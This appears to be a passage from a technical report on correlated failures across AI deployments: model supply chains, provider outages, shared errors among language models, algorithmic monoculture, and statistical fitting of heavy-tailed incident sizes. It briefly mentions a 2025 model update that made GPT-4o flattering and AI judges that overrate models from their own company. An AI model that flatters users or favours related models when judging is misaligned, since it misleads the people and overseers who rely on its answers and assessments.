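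This matters most when someone measures joint failures on common, minor faults and extrapolates to rare, serious ones. Under the normal copula, the chance that one deployment fails given that another has failed falls toward zero as faults get rarer (zero tail dependence). For faults with a 0.01% chance of occurring in each deployment, the normal copula gives a joint failure probability about a tenth of the t copula's, but still more than 200 times the probability for independent deployments. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* warns against reading zero tail dependence as independence.

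Gomes recommends copulas for AI services but wrongly lists the normal copula among those that create tail dependence. A larger obstacle, which Gomes does identify, is that there are no historical losses from AI catastrophes to fit the tail to. Analysts have to borrow data from cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and faulty model releases. Until there is better evidence, it makes sense to run several copulas and report the range of results.

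### How much rests on one component

The models above assume a group of deployments that share something, and researchers have looked for such groups by tracing which AI models descend from which. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) started from 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models, and identified 2,975 models they used. It then followed the records of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) in both directions and reached 109,211 models.

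The family trees are very uneven. Twenty-six root models have subtrees more than 1,000 models wide. The 161 models with subtrees more than 100 models wide account for 98,436 models, or 90.1% of the total. These figures overstate the concentration on the platform as a whole. The search began with models that applications already used and then collected their relatives, so a model with no relatives and no application could not enter the sample.

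Direct use of models is much less concentrated than their ancestry. Of the 2,975 models, 2,059 appeared in only one application, and the most popular, an image generator called FLUX.1-dev, appeared in 64. Two applications can therefore run models with different names and developers but share a flaw from a common ancestor, so counting independent units by model name alone will give too high a total.

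How far a flaw spreads through a model family tree depends on how often it survives further training. Most of the trees are at most two generations deep, although one reaches 40. If a flaw has a 90% chance of surviving each generation, it would remain in 81% of second-generation models and 1.5% of those 40 generations down. Nobody has measured the survival rate across these trees, so the number of descendants is only an upper limit on how many models could inherit a flaw.

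Of the 16,977 models with security flags that Nguyen and colleagues followed, only 136 had any derivatives. Almost half of the 419 derivatives came from four families, with 100, 50, 32 and 24 members. The other 132 models with derivatives averaged fewer than two each. A random sample of a few hundred flagged models would probably miss all four large families, making it look as though flaws hardly ever spread through derivatives.

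But a derivative of a flagged model is not necessarily vulnerable. Many flags concern the file format in which a developer saved the model, and a derivative saved in a safer format no longer has that problem. In the family of 24, four derivatives had switched to a safer format. The scanners had never checked most of those 24 models, so a missing flag is weak evidence that a model is safe. The database had flagged only 43 of the 419 derivatives, or 10%, but the true share of vulnerable derivatives could be well above or below that.

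Developers can also use a model without making a derivative of it. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of the flagged models, or 22%, named in public code, and 657 of them in 1,239 small web applications on Hugging Face. The model with 24 derivatives appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 of those applications. Counting only fine-tuned derivatives would have missed most of that model's users, though a mention in code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model.

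The software around the models is at least as concentrated. In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) mapped 13,486 software packages for building applications on language models. They found 2,571 dependency trees with a median size of 2 packages, a mean of 91 and a maximum of 5,205. About 2,485 packages depend on the one that connects programs to OpenAI's models, 1,891 of them directly. On average, a known security flaw reached 8 packages at the first step of dependency and 238 at the third, where the median was 31.

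These trees overlap heavily. Their sizes add up to about 234,000, or 17 times the number of packages, so they can't be treated as groups that fail independently. As with models, a package may depend on a faulty package without using the faulty part.

All of these studies count models or packages, but estimating how far harms spread requires counting deployments. A model with no descendants can serve millions of people through a company's own service, while one with 1,000 descendants may have few users. Public records of model ancestry also leave out most of what happens inside the companies that sell access to closed models. For closed models, the best evidence is the companies' own accounts of what went wrong.

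### When a provider's fault reaches its users

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was the simple case, in which OpenAI changed one model and the change reached users within two days. Faults in the systems that run a model can affect users less evenly. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described a fault that began on 5 August 2025, when its systems started sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, which lowered the quality of the answers. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change in how the company balanced traffic on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September and finished installing it on its own platforms by 16 September, six weeks after the fault began.

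The reach of a failure depends on whether we count requests or users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server. A small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who makes 45 requests has a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. The actual requests were not independent, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore had many bad answers while others had none, the same clustering as in the beta-binomial model, but within users.

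The fault was much rarer on other companies' cloud services that offered the same model. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Servers and routing determined which users shared the fault, so an analyst who treated all Sonnet 4 users as one group would have overestimated how far it spread.

### Splitting the fleet

An operator can reduce the variance by dividing deployments among several models. Suppose that deployments on the same model have ρ = 0.1, that deployments on different models are independent, and that every model has the same 1% failure rate. The mean stays at 10, and the variance becomes

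p(1 − p)[N + ρ × Σ n(n − 1)]

where the sum runs over the models and n is the number of deployments on each.

| Division of 1,000 deployments | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| One model | 31.6 |
| 900 and 100 | 28.6 |
| 500 and 500 | 22.4 |
| Ten models with 100 each | 10.4 |

The variance depends on the squares of the group sizes, so the largest group contributes the most. Moving a tenth of the fleet to a second model as a backup lowers the standard deviation by less than 10%. Splitting the fleet equally among ten models lowers it by two thirds, but in the beta-binomial model it also reduces the share of months without any failure from 65% to 10%. The operator therefore has fewer very bad months but many more slightly bad ones. The benefit shrinks if the models tend to fail on the same tasks or run on the same servers.

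## Do different models fail together?

Splitting 1,000 deployments equally among ten models lowers the standard deviation of monthly failures from 31.6 to 10.4 if the models fail independently. An organisation that buys from several suppliers to spread its risk is relying on that independence. But the suppliers train similar systems on much of the same public text, and most measurements show their models failing on the same tasks.

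### The monoculture argument

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many organisations rely on the same algorithm to make decisions. It is like farmers all planting the same crop variety, which means one disease can destroy all their harvests. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

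In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates, using either its own human evaluators or an algorithm that both can buy. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked available candidate. The algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators, but it gives both firms the same ranking. If both use it, the second firm to choose has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluators would give it an independent ranking.

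Kleinberg and Raghavan prove their result under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people overall if neither used it. A firm that switches to the algorithm gains some accuracy but takes the strongest candidate from its competitor more often, and it has no reason to consider its competitor's loss.

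The size of the harm is disputed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. Raghavan has since become more sceptical. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture is less problematic than its critics suppose and doubt that it makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere.

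Using different companies' products does not prevent such exclusion either. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looked for inputs that every available system got wrong. It used records from 2020 to 2022 of commercial systems that classified text, faces or speech, with three competing systems for each task. On one set of spoken digits, the systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of the recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472), but all three failed on 12.9%. Joint failures were more common than independent errors would produce on all eleven datasets.

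Improvements to the systems did little for the people whom every system had failed. Cases that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the errors a system could have corrected, but only 10% of its improvement. Human experts may not fail independently either. When Toups and colleagues compared dermatologists with models that classify skin images, the dermatologists' successes and failures coincided even more than the models' did.

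### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. One dataset has 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and another has 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard. A third has 20 models' ratings of how well 60 résumés fit 30 jobs.

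For every pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On Helm, each question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

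The 60% agreement rate can't be used as the failure correlation ρ in the variance formula for a fleet. Two models that fail on exactly the same questions but always choose different wrong answers have a failure correlation of 1 and an agreement rate of zero. Agreement matters more when one model checks another's work, because a checker that makes the same mistake will approve it. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated weaker models for this reason, especially those from the same company.

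Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture raised agreement by 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, increasing one model's accuracy by one standard deviation raised agreement by about 5.5 points, more than twice the effect of sharing a company.

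Later studies disagree about whether better models are more alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of their behaviour that mispricing did not explain. More capable models were more similar in this respect. Coming from the same company had no significant effect, but 21 pairs of models is a small sample for detecting one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for computer programs, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. One possible reason is that accurate models get only the trickiest multiple-choice questions wrong, and those may have one especially tempting wrong answer.

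Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which interviews its top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not every exclusion was an error. In another simulation, firms hired the best people when they used the newest models, even though those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones. Choosing less accurate models to increase diversity can therefore make hiring worse.

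### What a mixed group is worth

Several studies from 2026 convert error correlations into an effective number of independent models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which AI agents bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had an error correlation of 0.70, which made them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%, and increasing the number of copies from 5 to 40 did not help.

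Between models from four different families, the correlation was 0.40. At that correlation, ten agents would be equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters, but only if each ran on a different model. Four agents, one from each family, would be equivalent to 1.8. The models were small, and the questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which probably raised the correlations.

Studies of other tasks found similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that its ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found that its 21 configurations of judges were worth 2.6.

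*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) collected rough estimates of quantities from 15 models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known.

| Study | Correlation within a model or family | Correlation between different models or families | Effective number |
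|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.40 | 2.2 for ten agents on different models |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.6 for 21 judges |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.65 for 30 estimates from different models |
| Spiro | not measured | 0.77 | 1.2 for three forecasters |

In the three studies that measured both, the correlation between models was 58% to 65% of the correlation within a model or family. Suppose the same proportion held for the fleet of 1,000 deployments, with ρ = 0.1 within each model and about 0.06 between models. Splitting the fleet among ten models would then lower the standard deviation from 31.6 to about 25 or 26, compared with 10.4 if the models failed independently. Using several suppliers would still help, but most of the benefit expected under independence would be lost.

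The choice of suppliers also matters. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict joint failures from ordinary text. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers with a standard algorithm, first separately and then in pairs. If two texts share many patterns, the compressed pair takes up little more space than one compressed text. They repeated this with the characters shuffled, to remove similarities that came only from using the same characters equally often.

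They then compared the results with the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Pairs whose texts shared fewer patterns made the same mistakes less often on all ten, after adjusting for accuracy and for similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation between diversity and shared errors was −0.216, a weak relationship that accounts for about 5% of the variation. The excess of shared errors over chance was 0.167 in the least diverse group of pairs and 0.086 in the most diverse, which is 48% lower. A buyer could use this method to choose between suppliers without a test with known answers, but even the most diverse pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

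Shared errors could also spread to people who consult the models. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The study tested whether the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts by more than their movement towards the true outcome would explain. For each percentage point of difference between the crowd's and the models' forecasts, the crowd moved an extra 0.023 points towards the models, with a 95% range of −0.027 to 0.073.

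The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also measured the crowd's new forecast soon after 1 February 2023, before the models it used existed, so it would have missed any influence that took longer to develop. Metaculus users are much better forecasters than these models and have little reason to copy them.

### Hard questions or hidden links?

Two models may fail together because some questions are hard for everyone, even if the models don't share data, designs or anything else that another supplier could change. This effect can be strong. Spiro's measure defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors simply because they face the same outcomes.

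In a less extreme example, half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each fail on 5% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones, and on any given question they fail independently. Each fails 30% of the time overall, so if their failures were independent across the whole test, both would fail on 9% of questions. In fact both fail on (0.05² + 0.55²)/2, or 15.25%. The failure correlation is 0.30, although there is no link between the models.

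Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to separate the two effects using records of 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median agreement between models, corrected for their accuracy, was 0.498. Adjusting for each question's difficulty left a median correlation of −0.018. The two figures are on different scales, so the gap between them does not measure exactly how much of the agreement is explained by difficulty. In a new test of ten models on 1,500 questions, a small link of 0.068 remained.

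The study's credibility is modest. It appeared on a newsletter's website with a bot as co-author, and outsiders cannot rerun the full analysis from the published data. Only about 4% of possible model pairs had answered enough of the same questions to be compared.

Stronger work comes from Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 monoculture paper, and Nikhil Garg co-wrote *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They reanalysed the same two leaderboards with item response theory, a method for scoring exams. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

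P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, a describes how well the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. When d was the same for every question, most pairs of models looked strongly correlated. When it could vary, the correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

But the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, it classifies the questions in that blind spot as hard and detects no correlation beyond that difficulty. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which seemed almost unrelated when analysed alone. The correlation between them reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, which could answer some of the supposedly hard questions. They also proved that a statistical model with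 enough hidden factors can fit any pattern of joint failures while treating the failures as independent given those factors.

An adjusted correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence of independence, especially when the models have similar origins. For the Helm models, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether links between the models were absent or hidden. On the more varied Hugging Face leaderboard, models clustered more by developer and family than by strength in particular subjects, and the researchers concluded that some monoculture was real.

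Toups and colleagues had chosen not to make such an adjustment, because a case that is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another or for people. They did check whether people also found the shared failure cases ambiguous or got them wrong, but this explained only part of the pattern.

### Why shared difficulty still matters

When models fail together, their users are affected at the same time, whatever the cause. The beta-binomial model also produces the fleet's very bad months through a shared failure probability, without links between deployments.

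Fortuna and Bertalanič found in 2.5 million estimates that each question shifted all of a model's estimates in the same direction. This shared error made up about 91% of the variance. On any given question, the errors of teammates running on the same model were otherwise practically uncorrelated. Averaging 30 estimates reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, whereas it would have reduced it by at least 74% without the shared error. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the disagreement within teams but left the shared error unchanged, so agreement after a discussion between agents is weak evidence that they are right.

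Correlations measured on a test still overstate the risk to most fleets, because a test gives every model the same questions, while deployments mostly receive different ones. If two deployments each draw their own question at random from the easy and hard ones above, they fail together 9% of the time, as they would if they were independent. If they face the same question in a tenth of cases, the failure correlation is a tenth of 0.30, or 0.03. Even at that level, 1,000 deployments are equivalent to about 32 independent ones. An estimate for a fleet therefore needs to include how often one difficult input, such as a new tax rule or a changed file format, reaches many deployments at once.

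A shared input can make different models fail in the same way. Ross and colleagues simulated a stock market in which all the traders ran on the same model, and repeated the simulation with three models. Each model kept prices close to the true value. But when every trader read the same misleading commentary, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the level in a market of random traders. Since this happened with all three models, switching suppliers would not have solved the problem.

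When models fail together, the best remedy depends on the cause. If related models share a flaw, moving some deployments to an unrelated model helps. If the task itself is hard, that model will probably fail too, and clarifying the instructions, sending difficult cases to people or giving the deployments different sources of information is more useful.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program and their programs failed together more often than expected by chance. Ron and colleagues ran 48 programs written by AI agents on a million test cases each. Some cases made only one program fail, but 429 made at least two fail, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake, made by agents from several companies and in three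 programming languages, was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them.

Letting three programs vote lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two sound programs could always outvote it. The worst group of three still failed 419 times, because at least two of its programs shared a mistake. Clearer instructions or a few well-chosen tests would probably reduce those failures more than adding a fourth supplier would.

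### Training models to fail differently

Developers could also try to train accurate models that fail on different cases. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study how far this is possible with a single dataset. For k simple yes-or-no classifiers, they measure the probability that all k get the same case wrong. If each classifier is trained on its own independent dataset and fails on that case with probability q, they all fail with probability q^k. For three classifiers with q = 10%, this is one in 1,000.

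Whether models trained on one shared dataset fail together depends on where their errors come from. Some errors come from random choices during training, such as the starting values, and training again with different choices can remove them. Others come from gaps in the data. Suppose a group makes up a share p of the population, and a classifier can learn to treat its members correctly only from examples of them. A dataset of 1/p people contains no member of the group about 37% of the time, and then every classifier trained on it may fail the group's members.

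A dataset t times as large misses the group with a probability of about e^(−t). Getting this below 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data, and below one in a million about 14 times as much. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the data any method needs to reduce the joint failure probability to γ grows in proportion to log(1/γ). Training more classifiers on the same data does not make up for the missing examples.

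Their positive result concerns replicable training methods, which usually produce exactly the same classifier from two different datasets if the random choices stay the same. These methods can reduce monoculture, even though they seem likely to cause it. The classifier hardly depends on which examples were in the dataset, so most of the variation comes from the random choices, which a developer can vary freely. The probability that all k classifiers fail on a case then shrinks exponentially with k, as long as one classifier alone is unlikely enough to fail on it.

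No one has shown that these guarantees carry over to language models, but experiments suggest that training choices matter there too. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers raters prefer. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. Accuracy also rose, by 10 percentage points in the larger version, so skipping this step to gain diversity would sacrifice a lot of accuracy.

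Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, was cheaper and lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. The ten copies were still worth only about two independent forecasters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* likewise found that its judges kept making the same errors across model families, prompt styles and random training seeds.

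## Heavy tails: where they come from and how to test for them

The fleets in the earlier examples all averaged ten failures a month, but their chances of a month with 500 failures differed enormously. Estimates of how far harm can spread depend heavily on such extreme sizes, which an operator may never have observed. Analysts usually describe them with a power law. Among events above some lower cutoff x_min, the share that exceed a size x is then

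P(X > x) ≈ (x / x_min)^(−α)

The tail exponent α measures how quickly events become rarer as their size increases, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Many papers instead report the exponent of the density, which is α + 1. A reported exponent of 1.7 therefore implies a finite mean if it is α, but not if it is the density exponent.

### Which moments exist

Events ten times as large are 10^α times as rare, so each tenfold range of sizes contributes 10^(1−α) times as much to the mean as the range below it. At α = 1.5 this ratio is 0.32, and the mean is finite. At α = 1 every range contributes equally, and below 1 each contributes more than the last. In either case the mean is infinite. The variance depends on squared sizes, which changes the ratio to 10^(2−α), so the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less. In general, the mean of X^m is finite only if m is less than α.

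| α | How many times rarer an event ten times as large is | Mean, as a multiple of x_min | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 | 10 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.5 | 32 | 3 | infinite |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | infinite |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.5 | finite |

Any real list of incidents has a finite average, but when α is 1 or less, that average tends to keep rising as the list gets longer, because a new largest incident can outweigh all the earlier ones combined. The largest of n incidents is typically around n^(1/α) times x_min. For 100 incidents, that is ten times x_min at α = 2 and 10,000 times x_min at α = 0.5.

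### Three sources of heavy tails

Contagion produces a heavy tail when R is close to 1. In the branching model described earlier, α is then 1/2, up to a cutoff of about 2/(1 − R)² deployments.

Deployments of very unequal size produce a heavy tail even without contagion. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 deployments serve 100 people each, 90 serve 1,000, nine serve 10,000 and one serves 100,000. A fault that hits one deployment at random and never spreads affects 370 people on average, but one time in 1,000 it affects 100,000. Deployments become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, so the tail exponent α is 1 up to the largest deployment. If a fault hits two random deployments instead of one, the chance of hitting the largest doubles, but α stays the same.

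Common shocks are the third source. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*, studied six years of power-line failures at an electricity company in the northeastern United States. They counted an event as large if it included at least ten outages. The tail exponent was 0.50 for events caused mainly by weather, 1.03 for trees and 2.51 for other causes. Weather caused 29 of the 558 large events, but if the fitted tails extend that far, it would cause about half of the events with 1,000 or more outages. Pooling all causes gives a single exponent of 1.3, which hides this difference. A database that mixes local AI faults with faulty updates to shared models could have the same problem.

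The exponent alone is not enough to identify the source of a heavy tail. A storm can bring down many lines without any line affecting another, yet the weather exponent matches the 1/2 of a critical branching process. Failures don't spread in the beta-binomial fleet with a failure correlation of 0.1 either, but its probability of exactly n failures in a month falls roughly as n^(−0.91) up to about 100 failures and exponentially after that. On a graph, this looks like a power law with a cutoff.

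### Fitting the tail

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) sets out a fitting procedure that several of the studies below use. We can illustrate it with 20 invented incidents that affected 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 50, 100 and 400 deployments.

For a given lower cutoff, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the α that makes the observed sizes most probable. For whole numbers it is approximately

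α = n / Σ ln(x_i / (x_min − ½))

where n is the number of incidents at or above the cutoff and the sum runs over them. For continuous amounts, such as dollars, the ½ drops out. A cutoff of 10 leaves eight incidents, whose logarithms are 0.05, 0.23, 0.46, 0.74, 1.15, 1.66, 2.35 and 3.74. They add up to about 10.4, so α = 8/10.4 = 0.77. The standard error is roughly α/√n, or 0.27, so eight incidents cannot settle whether α is above or below 1.

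To choose the cutoff, the analyst repeats this calculation for every candidate and picks the one whose fitted curve is closest to the data, as measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This is the largest gap between the observed and predicted share of incidents above any size. A cutoff of 10 gives the smallest gap of any candidate, about 9 percentage points, compared with about 11 for a cutoff of 12 and 13 for a cutoff of 6. The choice affects the estimate of α, which would have been 1.00 with a cutoff of 6. A cutoff that is too low includes incidents that do not follow the power law, while one that is too high discards data. In a deliberately difficult test, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 observations in the tail to find the cutoff reliably. They suggest at least 50 tail observations for estimating α.

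The next step is to check whether a power law is plausible. The analyst generates many artificial datasets that follow the fitted power law above the cutoff and resemble the real data below it, then fits a power law to each one from scratch. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets that lie further from their own fitted curves than the real data do from theirs. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A high p-value is weak support when there are few data. In their tests, samples of 100 observations from log-normal and exponential distributions typically passed too.

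The last step compares the power law with alternatives such as the log-normal and the truncated power law. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. In a truncated power law, the density is proportional to x^(−(α+1)) × e^(−λx), and the exponential factor makes it fall faster than a pure power law at large sizes. The analyst calculates how probable the data are under each model and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

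The choice between a power law and a log-normal changes estimates little within the range of the data but a lot beyond it. Suppose both models put the chance that a harm affects at least 100 deployments at 1%, and at least 1,000 at 0.1%. The power law then gives a probability 1.7 times as high as the log-normal for at least 10,000 deployments, and 27 times as high for at least a million.

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 datasets that people had described as following power laws. They rejected the power law for seven and found it fully convincing for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby-Dick*. For American blackouts, they estimated α at 1.3 ± 0.3 from 59 large events, and a log-normal fitted about as well.

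### Why a straight line is weak evidence

Taking logarithms of the power law gives ln P = −α ln x + constant, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Many researchers have therefore looked for such a line and measured its slope. But Clauset and colleagues show that small samples from a log-normal or an exponential distribution can also look roughly straight.

Fitting a line to the logarithms of a histogram can also give a badly wrong slope. In one test on 10,000 whole numbers generated with a true α of 1.5, this method gave 0.5, with a stated error of 0.1. An α of 0.5 would imply an infinite mean, but the true mean is finite. Maximum likelihood gave 1.49.

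*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) relied on a roughly straight line of this kind. It grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and estimated an exponent of about 2.53 for the number of reports per incident, but did not test whether other distributions fit better. The tail also depended on the grouping rule. The largest incident had 151 reports under the strict rule the paper adopted, whereas a looser rule had merged more than 260,000 reports into one incident. The figure of 151 may itself be an artefact, because the search retrieved only the 150 closest matches for each report by each of two methods. The number of reports also measures media attention rather than harm.

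### Peaks over threshold

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, can fit a tail without assuming a power law. In its peaks-over-threshold method, the analyst picks a high threshold u and models only how far events exceed it. For most common distributions, these excesses approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

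Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, there is a maximum size. Suppose 5% of faults affect more than 100 deployments and σ is 100. The chance that a fault affects more than 1,000 is then 0.5% if ξ = 1, but 0.0006% if ξ = 0. If ξ = −0.1, the chance is practically zero, and no fault can affect more than 1,100.

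Choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off as choosing x_min, since raising it improves the approximation but leaves fewer data points. Log-normal data are also hard to classify with this method. Their ξ is zero in the limit, but at practical thresholds they often look like a power law.

### Activity among AI agents

When AI agents work in teams, one measure of spread is how much activity a single contribution sets off. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, gave teams of 8 to 512 agents tasks in coding, planning, reasoning and question answering. They recorded about 1.5 million events in which agents delegated work or revised, contradicted or merged earlier contributions. They fitted the tails with the procedure of Clauset and colleagues:

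| What they counted | Density exponent | α | Lower cutoff | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events following one delegation | 2.28 | 1.28 | 5 | 118 |
| Successive revisions of a claim | 2.41 | 1.41 | 4 | 74 |
| Agents contradicting one claim | 2.16 | 1.16 | 4 | 83 |
| Claims combined in one merger | 2.71 | 1.71 | 3 | 33 |
| All events following one initial claim | 2.22 | 1.22 | 8 | 1,320 |

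A truncated power law fitted all five measures better than a pure power law or a log-normal. Truncation makes every moment finite, whereas a pure power law with α between 1 and 2 has a finite mean but an infinite variance. The significance of these differences in fit is probably overstated, because events in the same run influence one another and so carry less information than independent ones.

Venkatesh and Cui write that the density exponents stay between 2 and 3 across tasks and team structures, but the exponents in their breakdown range from 1.82 to 3.07, so α, which is one less, ranges from 0.82 to 2.07. Some of the fits also follow a power law over only a very narrow range of sizes. For mergers in question-answering tasks, the exponential factor starts to dominate at sizes of 4 to 7, barely above the lower cutoff of 3.

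The largest cascades of activity grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 0.85, a 34-fold increase from 8 agents to 512. This is close to the exponent of 1/α = 0.82 expected for the largest of a growing number of events. But larger teams also received more work, so the growth may not come from team size alone.

None of this measures harm, since a large cascade may be a long and useful discussion. Very high activity was associated with poor results, and 68% of the most active runs failed, but these failures were on test tasks and harmed no one outside the experiment.

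Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents, provides data from outside the laboratory. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyses 19.6 million comments on 4.2 million posts from the network's first eight months. It reports exponents of 2.22 for comments per post, 1.54 for posts per community and 2.40 for subscribers per community. If these are density exponents, as is usual with this kind of fit, the values of α are 1.22, 0.54 and 1.40. For comments per post, a pure power law was adequate during the launch phase, but a log-normal or a truncated power law fitted better over all eight months.

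De Marzo and colleagues also checked whether near-critical branching could explain the discussions. In a critical branching process, both the depth and the width of a discussion with n comments grow as n^0.5. On Moltbook, depth grew as n^0.1 and width as n^1.1, because agents mostly replied to the original post and rarely to each other. A popular post therefore resembles a common shock more than a chain of contagion. However, the test covered only discussions with fewer than 100 comments, and the fitted tail for comments starts at 100, so the largest discussions could have a different structure.

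Agents differed greatly in how much they wrote. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied 6,159 agents during Moltbook's first three and a half days and found a density exponent of 1.70 (α = 0.70) for posts and comments per agent. If a faulty agent's reach is proportional to how much it writes, this inequality alone would give reach a heavy tail. But these data, like the counts of comments and subscribers, measure activity, not harm.

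### The test on cyber losses

Insurance claims measure harm more directly. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find more than 150 cyber events with at least two victims in claims from 2020 to 2024. Four of these events, including the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, cost at least $1 billion each. The claims did not reliably show total economic losses, so the researchers measured each event's size by the number of organisations that claimed, adjusted for how many claims the dataset had from each year.

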